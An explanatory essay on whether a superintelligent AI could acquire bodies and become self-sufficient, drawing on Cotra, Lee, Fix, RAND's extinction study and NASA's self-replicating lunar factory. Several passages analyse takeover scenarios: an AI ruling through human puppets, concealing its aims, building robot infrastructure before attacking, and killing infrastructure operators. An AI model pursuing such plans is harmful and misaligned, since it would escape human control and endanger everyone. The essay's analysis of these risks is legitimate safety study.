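# The embodiment bottleneck: whether a superintelligent AI could acquire bodies, and knowledge of bodies, without human help

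## What the question is and where it came from

The embodiment bottleneck is a proposed limit on what an artificial intelligence could achieve by thinking alone. Critics of AI takeover scenarios, in which AI systems seize control of the world from humanity, argue that a machine, however intelligent, could not dominate physical life until it could build and maintain its own bodies and had learned by experiment how living things work. Some add that the machine would need this knowledge to build the bodies but could not get it without them. Whether the limit is real depends on biology, robotics and industrial engineering, and on what counts as acting without human help.

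By late 2026 AI systems prove major theorems and do software work that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer, but they run on machines that people build, power and repair. Building data centres, which house these machines, has increased the demand for manual work. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reported that such projects were driving up wages in the skilled trades and worsening a shortage of construction workers. *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (Killian, 2026) listed the lack of skilled workers among the obstacles to building. *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds* (Kalser, 2026) reported that the data centres' own employers were also short of skilled workers, and that the staffing company Kelly Services suggested recruiting from telecommunications and the electricity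 grid.

In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the AI systems now running. She said she did not know the true number and wanted somebody to map the whole chain of production.

A high degree of automation is a poor guide to whether machines could manage alone. Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100 per cent. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without tractors and harvesters, but they would fall to nothing without farmers, because the machines would stand idle. The two losses need not add up to 100 per cent, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra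 thinks AI agents may be close to being able to advance AI research unaided, even if only slowly. She treats the production of AI, which includes chip factories and power plants, as a separate and later problem.

### Superintelligence, bodies and self-sufficiency

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans, or large organisations of humans, at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the early 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Hossaini, 2025, *Modelling the Threat from AI*). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. He called this process an "intelligence explosion".

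Good's reasoning covers design but not the mining, casting, wiring and testing that turn a design into a working machine. The embodiment argument starts from that gap. An AI could put off the physical work for a time by improving only its own software, but Cotra expects that these gains would eventually run out and further growth would require more hardware.

The embodiment question concerns superintelligence in the ordinary sense, a still hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The term also has a new official meaning in the United States. An executive order of September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations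 or decisions towards goals that people have set, and so would include a spam filter.

A body consists of the sensors, moving parts, power supply and computing hardware through which a system acts on the world and keeps running. A robot is one kind of body. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, notes in an essay on his site The Technium that embodiment can also resemble a vehicle, a building or a vast network of small things. By this broad definition, every AI system already has a body. A language model's body is a data centre that people maintain, with its chips, cooling plant and grid connection.

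Dan Bruiger, who writes on the philosophy of science and AI, uses "embodiment" more strictly. In *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (2018), he argues that wiring a program to sensors and motors does not make it embodied, since organisms acquired their embodiment through a long evolutionary history of relations with an environment. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (2021), he adds that things matter to an organism because it depends on its surroundings to continue existing. The strict sense is useful for asking whether a machine could have interests of its own, but the broad sense is enough for asking whether it could run a mine or a power station.

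The third term comes from a thought experiment in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) in which every human suddenly dies. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if its members, using the chips, factories, power plants and robots at their disposal, "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". They would have to do all the physical and mental work of maintaining and enlarging the population.

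The thought experiment removes people but leaves everything they made, including mines, chip factories and textbooks. Self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense therefore rules out present help, meaning work people do for the system now, but allows inherited help, meaning the knowledge, machines and infrastructure people have already produced. Starting without inherited help would be much harder, and an argument that it is impossible would not show that self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense is impossible.

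Cotra's definition also depends on what people have deployed, not just on what AI systems are capable of doing. She imagines AI systems that could run power plants in a world where humans still do that job. If the humans died, the systems might struggle to build and deploy enough robots before the grid failed. She considers this dependence on deployment an advantage of the definition because she expects companies to automate AI production as soon as they can. Anyone who doubts that disagrees with her about the future in a substantive way, and the definition makes that disagreement explicit.

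Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks. But unless they were self-sufficient, they could not survive after killing everyone. The embodiment bottleneck is therefore a stronger objection to scenarios of human extinction than to scenarios in which people keep living and working under AI direction.

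### Three things "bodily knowledge" can mean

The claim that a machine lacks knowledge of bodies can mean different things. Knowledge about bodies consists of the facts and theories of biology, such as how a cell ages or how an immune system responds to an infection. Somebody has to discover these facts, but a reader can then learn them from a book or database without needing hands.

Bodily skill is knowing how to use a body. Lee's example in the debate with Cotra is picking something up without crushing it, which requires exactly the right amount of force. A student could memorise the anatomy of the hand and still drop an egg. Similarly, an employer can learn little from a good biology exam score about whether a candidate can repair a pump or move a measured drop of liquid between test tubes.

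Felt bodily experience is whatever one can learn only by having a living body, if such knowledge exists. The usual example is pain. In Bruiger's account, a hand jerks back from a hot surface by reflex, and if the tissue is still damaged, pain follows as a lasting signal to protect it. A textbook can describe the nerves and the signal, but philosophers still dispute whether any description could convey how the burn feels.

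For physical power, knowledge about bodies and bodily skill matter most. A system that repairs an electrical transformer has to understand the transformer and handle the tools, but it doesn't need to feel the weight of the spanner. A machine's lack of feeling therefore doesn't by itself show that it lacks power. One objection is that feeling gives an organism its goals, so a machine without feelings would never want anything and would pose no threat. Bruiger comes close to the view that goals depend on feeling, since he treats conscious feeling as the way an organism values things. But he also allows, in the 2021 paper, that valuing something need not involve conscious sensation, and he warns in his earlier paper that self-replicating machines might displace the natural world without ever becoming sentient.

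### How the argument developed

The argument arose partly in reply to a story told in the 2000s by enthusiasts for the "Singularity", a predicted moment when self-improving AI would transform the world. In the story, a machine works out in a few hours how proteins fold and emails orders to laboratories that make custom proteins. A courier delivers the proteins two days later, and once mixed, they assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced ones. Laboratory staff and a delivery driver do much of the physical work, although the enthusiasts emphasized the thinking.

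Kelly quoted the story in *Thinkism* (2008), on The Technium, and called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He replied that a useful AI would have to be embodied in the world and carry out experiments. Bruiger argued in his papers of 2018 and 2021 that a truly autonomous machine would have to be something like an organism, and that people would be wiser to build tools instead. In June 2023, after a series of open letters had warned that AI might cause human extinction, the political economist Blair Fix answered on his blog, Economics from the Top Down, that the existential risk is "precisely zero" without a body that sustains and reproduces itself. Ali Hossaini, an engineering researcher at King's College London, argued in his 2025 paper that the danger lies in machines that gather their own energy and maintain themselves, even if they are not very intelligent.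 Cotra and Lee then treated self-sufficient AI as an engineering question and estimated when it would arrive. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

Several of these writers seem to have reached the argument independently, since neither Bruiger's 2021 paper nor Hossaini's 2025 paper includes any of the others in its reference list. They draw opposite lessons from similar observations. Kelly told readers that they could relax, and Fix dismissed talk of extinction as scaremongering. Bruiger would have engineers stay away from machines that modify and reproduce themselves, while Hossaini wants technical standards to restrict machines that draw energy directly from their environment. They differ largely because they disagree about how hard it would be to give a machine a body that keeps itself going. Fix suspects that only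 evolution over immense periods could do it, while Hossaini thinks that engineers in several countries are already working on some of the parts.

### Needing a body to think and needing one to act

An older dispute is about whether a machine needs a body to be intelligent at all. From the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human intelligence depends on a practical, bodily familiarity with the world that no set of formal rules could capture. Researchers in embodied cognition later made the related argument that perception and reasoning depend on what kind of body an animal has and how it moves. Bruiger continues this line of thought by asking whether a machine would have to be an artificial organism to have general intelligence.

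The embodiment bottleneck does not depend on the outcome of that dispute. A program that can prove a theorem in a data centre without arms may still be unable to replace a failed cooling pump. Kelly considers an intermediate position in the later essay on The Technium, that a body may be necessary for creating an intelligence but not for operating it, though he suspects that AI with a body would keep a better grip on common sense. Hossaini cites the reverse case, a crude robot of the 1990s that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects with only a simple neural network. Lee separates the two questions most clearly. As Cotra recounted in their debate, he would not be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but he doubts that it would have enough bodies to use them.

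## The argument, premise by premise

The points that Kelly, Fix, Bruiger and others made separately combine into five premises and a conclusion:

1. Dominating physical life requires acting on matter.
2. Acting on matter reliably and for a long time requires bodies that the system can maintain and replace.
3. Building such bodies, and overcoming living opponents, requires empirical knowledge that nobody has yet recorded.
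4. That knowledge comes only from physical experiment.
5. Experiment requires bodies.
6. Therefore a system without human help cannot begin.

Different evidence bears on each premise. The need for maintenance in premise 2 depends on how well robots work and on closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a self-reproducing system can supply. Studies of laboratories and factories bear on premise 3, because skilled workers know things that no manual contains. Premise 4 would weaken if reasoning and simulation could replace many experiments. Automated laboratories, where software already directs machines that people built, provide the relevant evidence on premise 5. Premises 3 to 5 form a circle, which may break if crude bodies are good enough for the first experiments.

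Premise 1 is close to true by definition, but it doesn't specify whose hands the system must use. A program that persuades an engineer to open a valve has acted on matter through the engineer. Premise 2 adds that the system must be able to maintain and replace the hands it uses. Whether that is true depends on what "dominating" means.

### Harm, control and survival

An AI system could do great harm by killing many people or wrecking the infrastructure they depend on. It could take political control, leaving people alive but under its direction. Or it could continue to run and grow after everyone has died. Only this last outcome plainly requires self-sufficiency. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online essay, similarly argues that an AI without robots could kill everybody and itself, or could rule by enslaving people, but that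 to rule a world without humans it would need infrastructure that runs without them.

To do great harm, a system needs working equipment only until the harm is done. A system whose data centre will fail in a month for lack of a pump can still do a month of damage. The attacker may also be human. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed two broad paths to catastrophe that worry experts: people using powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it. AI that helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon doesn't need a body, because that person can do the physical work.

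A system acting alone might kill people even though it depended on them. It might be able to complete its objective without surviving, or it might be wrong about what it needed to survive. Suppose it believed its robots could run the electricity grid, killed the grid's operators and then found that the robots could not replace a burnt-out transformer. The system would fail, but too late to help anyone. Dependence on people gives an AI a reason for restraint only if it aims to survive and understands what keeps it running.

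Political control requires many working bodies, but they can be human. In his debate with Cotra, Lee said that an AI model could run a whole society if people were willing to act as its bodies. It would make the high-level decisions and direct people through cameras and earpieces. He thought this might be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he doubted that people would put up with it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that even AI systems of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and command more resources, which would give them the advantage if they acted together.

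An AI that ruled through people would remain vulnerable to them. It would need a constant supply of electricity, which people can survive without, and it might run in a few data centres that its opponents could bomb, sabotage or disconnect. Grid workers could also go on strike. Premise 2 therefore gives some reason to doubt that an AI could keep political control, since a ruler without bodies has to keep its workforce obedient, but it does not show that an AI could never gain control.

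Some people who expect an AI takeover assume that AI will get bodies first. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes superintelligences that control the best current robots from a data centre, or coach unskilled workers through building tasks by phone. Whoever first built a robot economy this way would gain enormous economic and military advantages, so the pressure to build one would be strong. Kokotajlo expects takeover and human extinction to follow by default. He can accept premise 2 in full, because in his scenario people help to build the bodies.

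The essay on robotic infrastructure describes a similar scenario in which the AI first takes power in one country, ruling through human puppets. Robots there build more robots, and the AI attacks everyone else only after the infrastructure is comparable in size to the world economy. The essay suggests that construction might take around a year, with chip factories the main difficulty, but gives no calculation. Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to go from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or more affordable, repairable robots. The difference matters because the country would be most vulnerable to attack during construction.

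### RAND's four requirements for extinction

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the study's lead author, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

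Nuclear war would probably leave some survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are so numerous and so widely spread. Disease could come closer to causing extinction, but a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Warming from carbon dioxide would leave some places habitable, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger industrial greenhouse gases would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

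The team identified four capabilities an AI would need. It would have to adopt human extinction as an objective, and gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or missile launch systems. It would have to persuade people to help it and conceal what it was doing for long enough. Finally, it would have to keep operating without human support. Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an attempt would fail if any capability was missing. They also considered it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

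RAND's hypothetical AI thus begins with human help and later does without it, whereas the conclusion of the embodiment argument concerns a system that has no help from the start. The study supports the view that bodies matter for extinction, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would have to acquire them alone.

The need to carry on without people is also a weaker requirement than self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense. Vermeer includes it because follow-up action would be necessary once society began to collapse. Hunting down isolated survivors might take years, but an AI could perhaps do it with stored fuel and spare parts, without making a new chip. Vermeer's reason also applies better to disease than to greenhouse gases, which would stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. If an AI released enough of them before the economy failed, it might not need to do anything more.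 Cotra said in the debate with Lee that self-sufficiency "seems like a requirement" for complete extinction. That is right for an AI that intends to survive, but less clear for one that doesn't.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study overlooks political control. An AI that governed people could order some of them to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. It would not need to hurry, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it. This objection depends on the AI being able to keep its subjects obedient for as long as it needed them. If it could, they might also build the robots that would replace them, and premise 2 would only delay extinction.

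### Fix's case from evolution

Fix reaches a much stronger conclusion than RAND. On Economics from the Top Down, he first distinguishes intelligence from competence. By intelligence, people usually mean what they do consciously, such as language, logic and science. Competence is the ability to survive and reproduce, which is what evolution rewards. Fix describes most competence with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". Bacteria live in extreme environments without understanding biochemistry, and birds fly without a theory of aerodynamics. He thinks talking machines impress people because humans are social primates who use language, so people imagine that the machines also have the hidden competences of a living body.

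Fix illustrates the gap by asking what an AI eats for breakfast. A person's breakfast comes through a long supply chain, and machines would need some equivalent. The person's cells then turn the food into energy and new tissue without the person having to understand how. These abilities evolved over billions of years through an immense amount of trial and error. Machines did not inherit them, and depend on a brittle energy supply that engineers design and people maintain. Fix estimates that if people stopped repairing and powering the server farm that runs ChatGPT, its intelligence would last "a few seconds at best".

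Fix allows that machines might learn to sustain and copy themselves, but he considers the problem immense because matter can break down in countless ways and become self-sustaining in very few. He writes that nobody has any idea how to make robots that forage for energy or repair their own circuits. He bets that machines could outdo living things at survival and reproduction only by evolving from something small. The best approach, in his view, would be to design an artificial cell and let it evolve for a billion years, and even then it would more likely die out than become as clever and tenacious as humans. Since people could always pull the plug on a machine without a self-sustaining body, he puts the existential risk at "precisely zero."

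Fix's description of the server farm is a fair account of how much AI depends on people now. But his figure of zero also depends on people noticing the danger and being able to switch the system off before it does irreversible harm. Fix points out that calculators, combined with a knowledge of physics, helped twentieth-century armies aim their weapons. He attributes that danger to the people using the tools, which is reasonable for a calculator but less so for a system that chooses its own targets. And since he says that machines could "maybe" learn to sustain themselves, his zero applies only as long as they haven't.

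How long that might be depends on whether evolution is the only process that can produce a self-sustaining body. Evolution is one design process among several. It has no foresight, and every intermediate form has to survive and breed. Engineers can test a part on a bench, abandon a design that fails, copy one that works into a thousand machines, and study the organisms that evolution has already produced. They have designed aircraft that fly faster than birds and carry far heavier loads.

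The comparison with aircraft also has a limit, as Lee pointed out in the debate. Engineers are nowhere close to building an actual bird, with its energy efficiency and ability to land on a branch. Lee thinks the human body might pose a similar problem. A cut finger heals, for example, and conventional manufacturing has no equivalent. If running an industrial economy depended on such abilities, machines might need a different kind of technology, which could take decades to develop.

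However, a population of machines might manage without healing if it could replace whatever broke. Lee accepted that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could get by with robots that broke down once a week, if it kept repairing or replacing them. He expects the real number to be far larger, so the cost and frequency of repairs would matter much more. Fix's objection is therefore about reliability and scale, which engineers can measure and improve.

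In 2023 Fix cited driving as a basic skill that people take for granted and machines struggle to copy. In 2026 Lee said that the robotaxi company Waymo basically had working self-driving technology, although it would need years to expand. Waymo's software had already handled about 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years earlier, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take. Engineers did reproduce an ability that Fix traced to millions of years of evolution, but they did it slowly, and people still build and repair the vehicles.

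### Whether a body has to produce itself

A more theoretical form of the argument relies on autopoiesis, the continual production and repair of oneself, which some biologists take to define life. Bruiger writes that an organism's "primary output is itself". He calls robots and other tools "allopoietic", meaning that people design them to produce something other than themselves. He thinks embodiment requires an evolutionary history, which engineers may be unable to duplicate. He doubts that simulated evolution, though faster than natural evolution, would be equivalent to it, because a simulated environment is a human model and nobody can prove that a model of nature is complete.

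Jaeger (2023) explains in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* how a cell produces itself. Its metabolism makes proteins, fats and nucleic acids, which fold and assemble correctly only in the chemical conditions inside the cell. Membranes and transport proteins maintain those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves. They are also products of that assembly, so each process depends on the others. The enzymes that read the cell's DNA are themselves made by reading DNA, so a cell has no clean division between hardware and software. Engineers separate the two in computers so that one machine can run many programs.

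Jaeger argues that self-production is also the source of an organism's goals. A bacterium acts to stay alive, and nobody assigned it that goal. An algorithm's goals come from outside, even when long training obscures their origin, and Jaeger holds that putting the algorithm in a robot does not change this. He concludes that current AI methods will not produce true agents and that superintelligence is a myth.

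Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue in *Glamour muscles* that robots imitate the outward form of life without taking part in their own upkeep, because people form, adapt and maintain their bodies for them. A phone can give increasingly urgent warnings about its battery, but it has nothing at stake, because a phone that "dies" works again after charging. Beaulieu and Kriegman acknowledge that some robots can change shape or rejoin their parts to recover from damage. As of 2023, though, robots could not grow new structures as a developing animal does.

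These accounts describe real differences between organisms and machines, but those differences do not determine what machines could do. How effectively a machine can pursue a goal does not depend on where the goal came from. A mining robot programmed to extract copper, for example, could continue after its programmers died. The embodiment argument is also about what a system could do once it is superintelligent, so Jaeger's doubts about superintelligence are a separate objection.

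Each machine also doesn't have to produce itself. The enzymes in Jaeger's cell maintain one another as a set, and none makes its own replacement unaided. An industry could work in a similar way. A robot that made only motors would be allopoietic, but a population in which some machines made motors, others made chips and others repaired them all could reproduce itself as a whole. Self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense is likewise a property of a whole population. Such a population would lack the cell's fusion of hardware and software, but it would not obviously need that fusion to keep running.

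Jaeger accepts that computers can emulate autopoietic processes, and cites self-producing patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of simple units that change state according to fixed rules. He denies that such an emulation could capture everything a living system can do, but an incomplete one might still be enough to run a power station. A pattern that copies itself inside a computer needs no ore, bearings or lubricant, though, so we can infer little from his concession about whether a physical industry could copy itself.

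The phone that "dies" and revives points to an advantage machines have over organisms. An animal dies if its metabolism stops, whereas a robot can sit without power for weeks and restart when another machine reconnects it. A machine population could therefore survive interruptions that would kill a living one, as long as some part of it kept working. Bruiger does not treat the lack of autopoiesis as a guarantee of safety, since the self-replicating machines he warns about "are not autopoietic systems".

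### Machines that reproduce without being clever

Hossaini bases his warning about self-maintaining machines on a biological definition of an agent as a system that can reproduce and capture energy for its own metabolism. Bacteria meet this definition, but viruses do not because they are inert outside the cells they infect. Organisms had this kind of agency long before they had much intelligence, and simple ones can do surprisingly complex things. Bees can solve counting tasks without a concept of number, by scanning targets with particular flight movements. A slime mould found solutions to a difficult mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light.

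Hossaini argues that machines might follow the same path. If a simple robot could produce its own replacements, it might spread like zebra mussels, an invasive species, and do widespread damage without being intelligent. He considers Good's intelligence explosion logically possible but biologically implausible, and regards such machines as the nearer danger. He proposes limits on machines that gather their own energy, and energy audits of digital systems to detect agency that emerged unplanned. He also wants researchers to search the internet for anomalous flows of energy and information, much as astronomers search for radio signals from aliens. He would borrow containment methods from epidemiology.

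Software has come closer to this picture than robots have. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* (2026) that researchers have built a prototype computer virus that uses AI models to break into computers, then runs on their processors while it looks for more. The program can copy itself but not the computers or their power supply, so in Hossaini's terms it is more like a virus than a bacterium.

Hossaini does not explain how a simple robot would come to make its own replacements, and his argument is also open to Fix's question about where such robots are. He also treats gathering energy and self-production as nearly the same thing. A robot with solar panels can gather energy for years without making another robot, which would take motors, circuits, structural parts and the means to assemble them. A bacterium inherits its copying machinery from earlier bacteria, but the first self-reproducing robot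 would have no such ancestors. Even if it were very simple, somebody or something intelligent would probably have to design it.

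## What a machine would need in order to maintain and reproduce itself

Anyone designing a self-reproducing machine would first have to address several arguments that such a machine is impossible. One is that a machine seems able to make only things simpler than itself, as an assembly line makes cars, so each generation would be simpler than the last. Another is that a machine working from a plan of itself also seems to need a plan of that plan, and so on without end. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, describes these arguments and the mathematician John von Neumann's mid-twentieth-century answer to them.

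### Von Neumann's constructor

Von Neumann's machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a description. The constructor reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine. The copier duplicates a description without acting on it. The controller passes the description to the constructor and then to the copier, puts the new copy inside the new machine, and switches it on. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such designs, explains that when the description is of the constructor, copier and controller themselves, the result is a second complete machine that carries its own description and can repeat the process.

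The machine avoids the endless series of plans by using the description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, while the copier duplicates its marks without interpreting them, as a photocopier can duplicate a page in any language. The description therefore doesn't have to include a description of itself. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for the next cell.

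In one version, the machine moves about among spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the right one, and either throws it back or joins it to the growing copy. Von Neumann described this version only informally. He then worked out a mathematical version on an endless chequerboard, in which each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. He could prove that a suitable pattern on this board would build a copy of itself, but he died before finishing the details. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, credits a later researcher, Thatcher, with completing them. The constructor can build any inactive pattern on the board, an ability that a comment quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to copy itself.

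The proof shows that a machine can make another as complex as itself. Von Neumann thought that machines lose complexity from one generation to the next only if they start below some minimum level. But he assumed a supply of finished parts, and recognised that this might leave out the more important half of the problem. If the parts are complicated enough, reproduction becomes trivial. For example, a robot could "reproduce" by putting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot.

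The proof also barely covers maintenance. Stray signals easily disrupt the chequerboard machine, and it cannot inspect an unfamiliar square to find out its state, so it has little ability to repair itself or another machine. In the 1970s Richard Laing studied machines that could inspect each other, and found that such a machine could copy another without starting from a full description. An AI that inherited a factory but not its drawings might similarly copy the equipment by taking it apart and measuring it. Measurements would give the shape of a turbine blade, but not necessarily the casting and heat treatment that made it strong.

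### Closure and NASA's lunar factory

Closure is the engineering version of the question von Neumann set aside. The NASA team, which met at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980, divided it into matter, energy and information. A system has matter closure if it can turn the raw materials around it into every part it contains. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do so. It has information closure if it can direct all the work. The system also has to make enough of each part, and make them quickly enough.

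Making one missing part can require other missing parts. A factory that lacks bearings needs a machine to make them, and that machine has parts of its own. The team reasoned that the list of parts eventually ends if making each one adds, on average, less than one new part to the list, and otherwise grows forever. The list does end in the world economy, where all machines are made with other machines, although people operate them. The team did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

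To see whether a small set was plausible, the team sketched a factory that would start as a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, a mass chosen partly because NASA could foresee launching that much. Robots from the lander would level the ground and pave it by melting lunar soil with focused sunlight. They would then unpack a circular factory 120 metres across under a canopy of solar cells. Mining robots would bring in soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful elements, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble parts. The estimated masses of the components added up to between 63 and 146 tons, and the factory would nominally need 1.7 megawatts of power. Running it would take about 2 gigabytes of computer memory, and a description complete enough to copy it would take about 34 gigabytes.

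The seed would spend a year unpacking and then make its own weight in machinery every working year, which the report's growth table equates with two calendar years. The report's best-known projection is that output could reach about a million tons a year after ten working years. This also assumes that every existing machine helps to build the next factory. If each factory built only its own replica, output in the tenth working year would be 51,200 tons.

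The team achieved matter closure on paper largely by doing without rare elements. American industry used 84 elements, and a lunar factory that needed all of them in the same proportions would have to process nearly 3,000 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product and might take centuries to copy itself. Cutting the list to 18 elements reduced the soil required to about 45 kilograms. Most of the saving comes from giving up the last few per cent of materials, since even the 84-element design could supply over 90 per cent of its own mass from at most 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Hydrogen remained a weak point because a year's soil would yield only about 200 kilograms, all of which the chemical plant would need even if leaks were limited to 5 per cent.

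The figure of 90 to 96 per cent closure often quoted for this factory comes from earlier studies of space factories that did not reproduce. A typical example, described on the National Space Society's website, is a plant for building solar power satellites that would be roughly 90 per cent lunar material. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent in these studies was "vitamin parts", which were light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA team aimed for complete closure in its own design, though it thought that importing 5 to 10 per cent might be cheaper. The team did not list every part and check that the factory could make it, and Freitas and Gilbreath describe the numbers as crude estimates meant to prove a principle.

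The team also proposed a series of demonstrations on Earth that indicate where the difficulty lies. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to make another to show that it had inherited the ability. The robot would next assemble other useful objects. Then it would receive only metal bars, ingots and sheets, and have to make its own parts and the machines that shape them. In the last demonstration it would receive only soil and ore. A robot arm that assembles another from a kit would pass the first test, but would still be far from running an industry.

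Most later designs accept that the system will need some imports at first. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes landing as little as 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People on Earth would operate it remotely at first, and each generation of machines would make more of the next, until the industry needed no imports. By then it would have between 156 and 40,000 tons of equipment. A more recent design by Yordanov and Sotirov, described in Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing*, keeps imported processors and precision measuring equipment in a protected central machine, because the lunar factory could not make them.

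A superintelligence would make information closure much easier than it looked to NASA. In 1979 one expert doubted that a mechanical digger could work without a driver. The NASA team disagreed the following year, but still thought its mining robots would need vision software beyond anything then available. By definition, a superintelligence could do most of the thinking such work requires, though it might lack know-how that factory workers have never written down. The factory would still contain the same amount of hydrogen, however, and would still need some way to make ball bearings.

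### When some parts run out or wear out

Suppose a population of machines makes a share *c* of each new machine by weight and takes the rest from a stock of parts that it cannot replace. Each ton of machinery uses up 1 − *c* tons of the stock. A stock of *S* tons therefore supports a total output of

*S* / (1 − *c*).

With a closure *c* of 0.95, one ton of imported parts is enough for 20 tons of machines. With a closure of 0.99, it is enough for 100 tons, so the last few per cent matter a great deal. But unless *c* reaches 1, production stops when the imported parts run out.

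Weight can be a misleading measure of closure. A robot that lacks only a few grams of chips is 99.9 per cent complete by weight but does not work. Light parts are easy to stockpile, however, which helps a machine population that has had time to prepare.

Machines also wear out. Let each robot, with its share of the factories, add *b* robots a year, and let robots last *L* years on average. In a large population, about 1/*L* of the robots fail each year, so the population grows at a rate of

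*b* − 1/*L*.

If two robots together produce one new robot a year, the production rate per robot, *b*, is 0.5. If robots have a lifetime, *L*, of one year, the population's growth rate is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the population halves about every 1.4 years. If they last five years, the growth rate is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the population doubles about every 2.3 years. The break-even lifetime is two years. How long robots last is therefore as important as how fast factories can build them. Repairs lengthen *L* but lower *b*, since robots doing repairs are not building new ones.

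Both limits apply to a population that starts with 100 tons of robots, the five-year lifetime above, 99 per cent closure and 10 tons of imported parts. Those parts are enough for 1,000 tons of new robots. The population would grow to 700 tons in about six and a half years, having lost 400 tons to wear, and for the first six years an observer could easily mistake it for a self-sufficient one. It would then run out of imported parts and, if it could not salvage them from dead robots, shrink by half every three and a half years.

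### The supply chain of an AI data centre

On Earth, an AI that outlived humanity would inherit a supply chain that already has something close to matter closure, but it would lack the people who operate it. The stages of that chain can be compared by how much of the work machines could take over and how many other industries each stage relies on. Any ranking is rough without the map of the whole chain that Cotra asked for.

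Mining is in some ways the easiest requirement to meet. Several companies already use driverless trucks to haul ore, and Earth's ores are far more concentrated than lunar soil. Cities would also contain enormous quantities of refined steel, copper and aluminium that nobody was using. It would be harder to supply the many uncommon elements that chips and motors use in small amounts, because each has its own mines and refineries. A machine population could reduce the number of elements it needed only by redesigning its equipment, as NASA did.

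How hard it is for a machine to maintain and reproduce its power supply depends heavily on how it generates power. NASA rejected a nuclear plant for the Moon because it would be too heavy and too hard to copy. Solar panels have no moving parts and can work for decades, so an AI that inherited them would have more time than one that inherited gas turbines, which need fuel and regular overhauls. Solar power would still require batteries, switches and transformers. A large transformer is mostly steel, copper and insulation, but factories build each one largely by hand, and replacements can take years to arrive.

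Cooling a data centre takes pumps, pipes, fans and heat exchangers. Most of these are fairly simple to make, apart from the bearings, seals and control electronics, so a self-maintaining system could make a large share of its own cooling equipment. The equipment needs constant attention, though, because a leaking seal that a technician could replace in an hour can shut down a row of servers.

Chip fabrication almost certainly has the lowest closure. An advanced chip goes through many hundreds of steps over several months, in a factory that filters dust from the air and uses extremely pure chemicals. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. A single machine weighs more than NASA's whole lunar seed, and the NASA team allowed about three tons for all the equipment that would make the lunar factory's electronics. The machine has around 100,000 parts,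 including mirrors and lasers that only a few specialist firms can make. To close this part of the chain, an automated system would have to build the lithography machine, do the work of its suppliers and make the instruments those suppliers use to check their work.

Repair depends heavily on the other stages. A robot with capable hands could keep a data centre running by replacing failed servers with spares, provided it had a good diagnosis, which a superintelligence could supply. Eventually, however, the spares would run out, and the robot would need a new chip.

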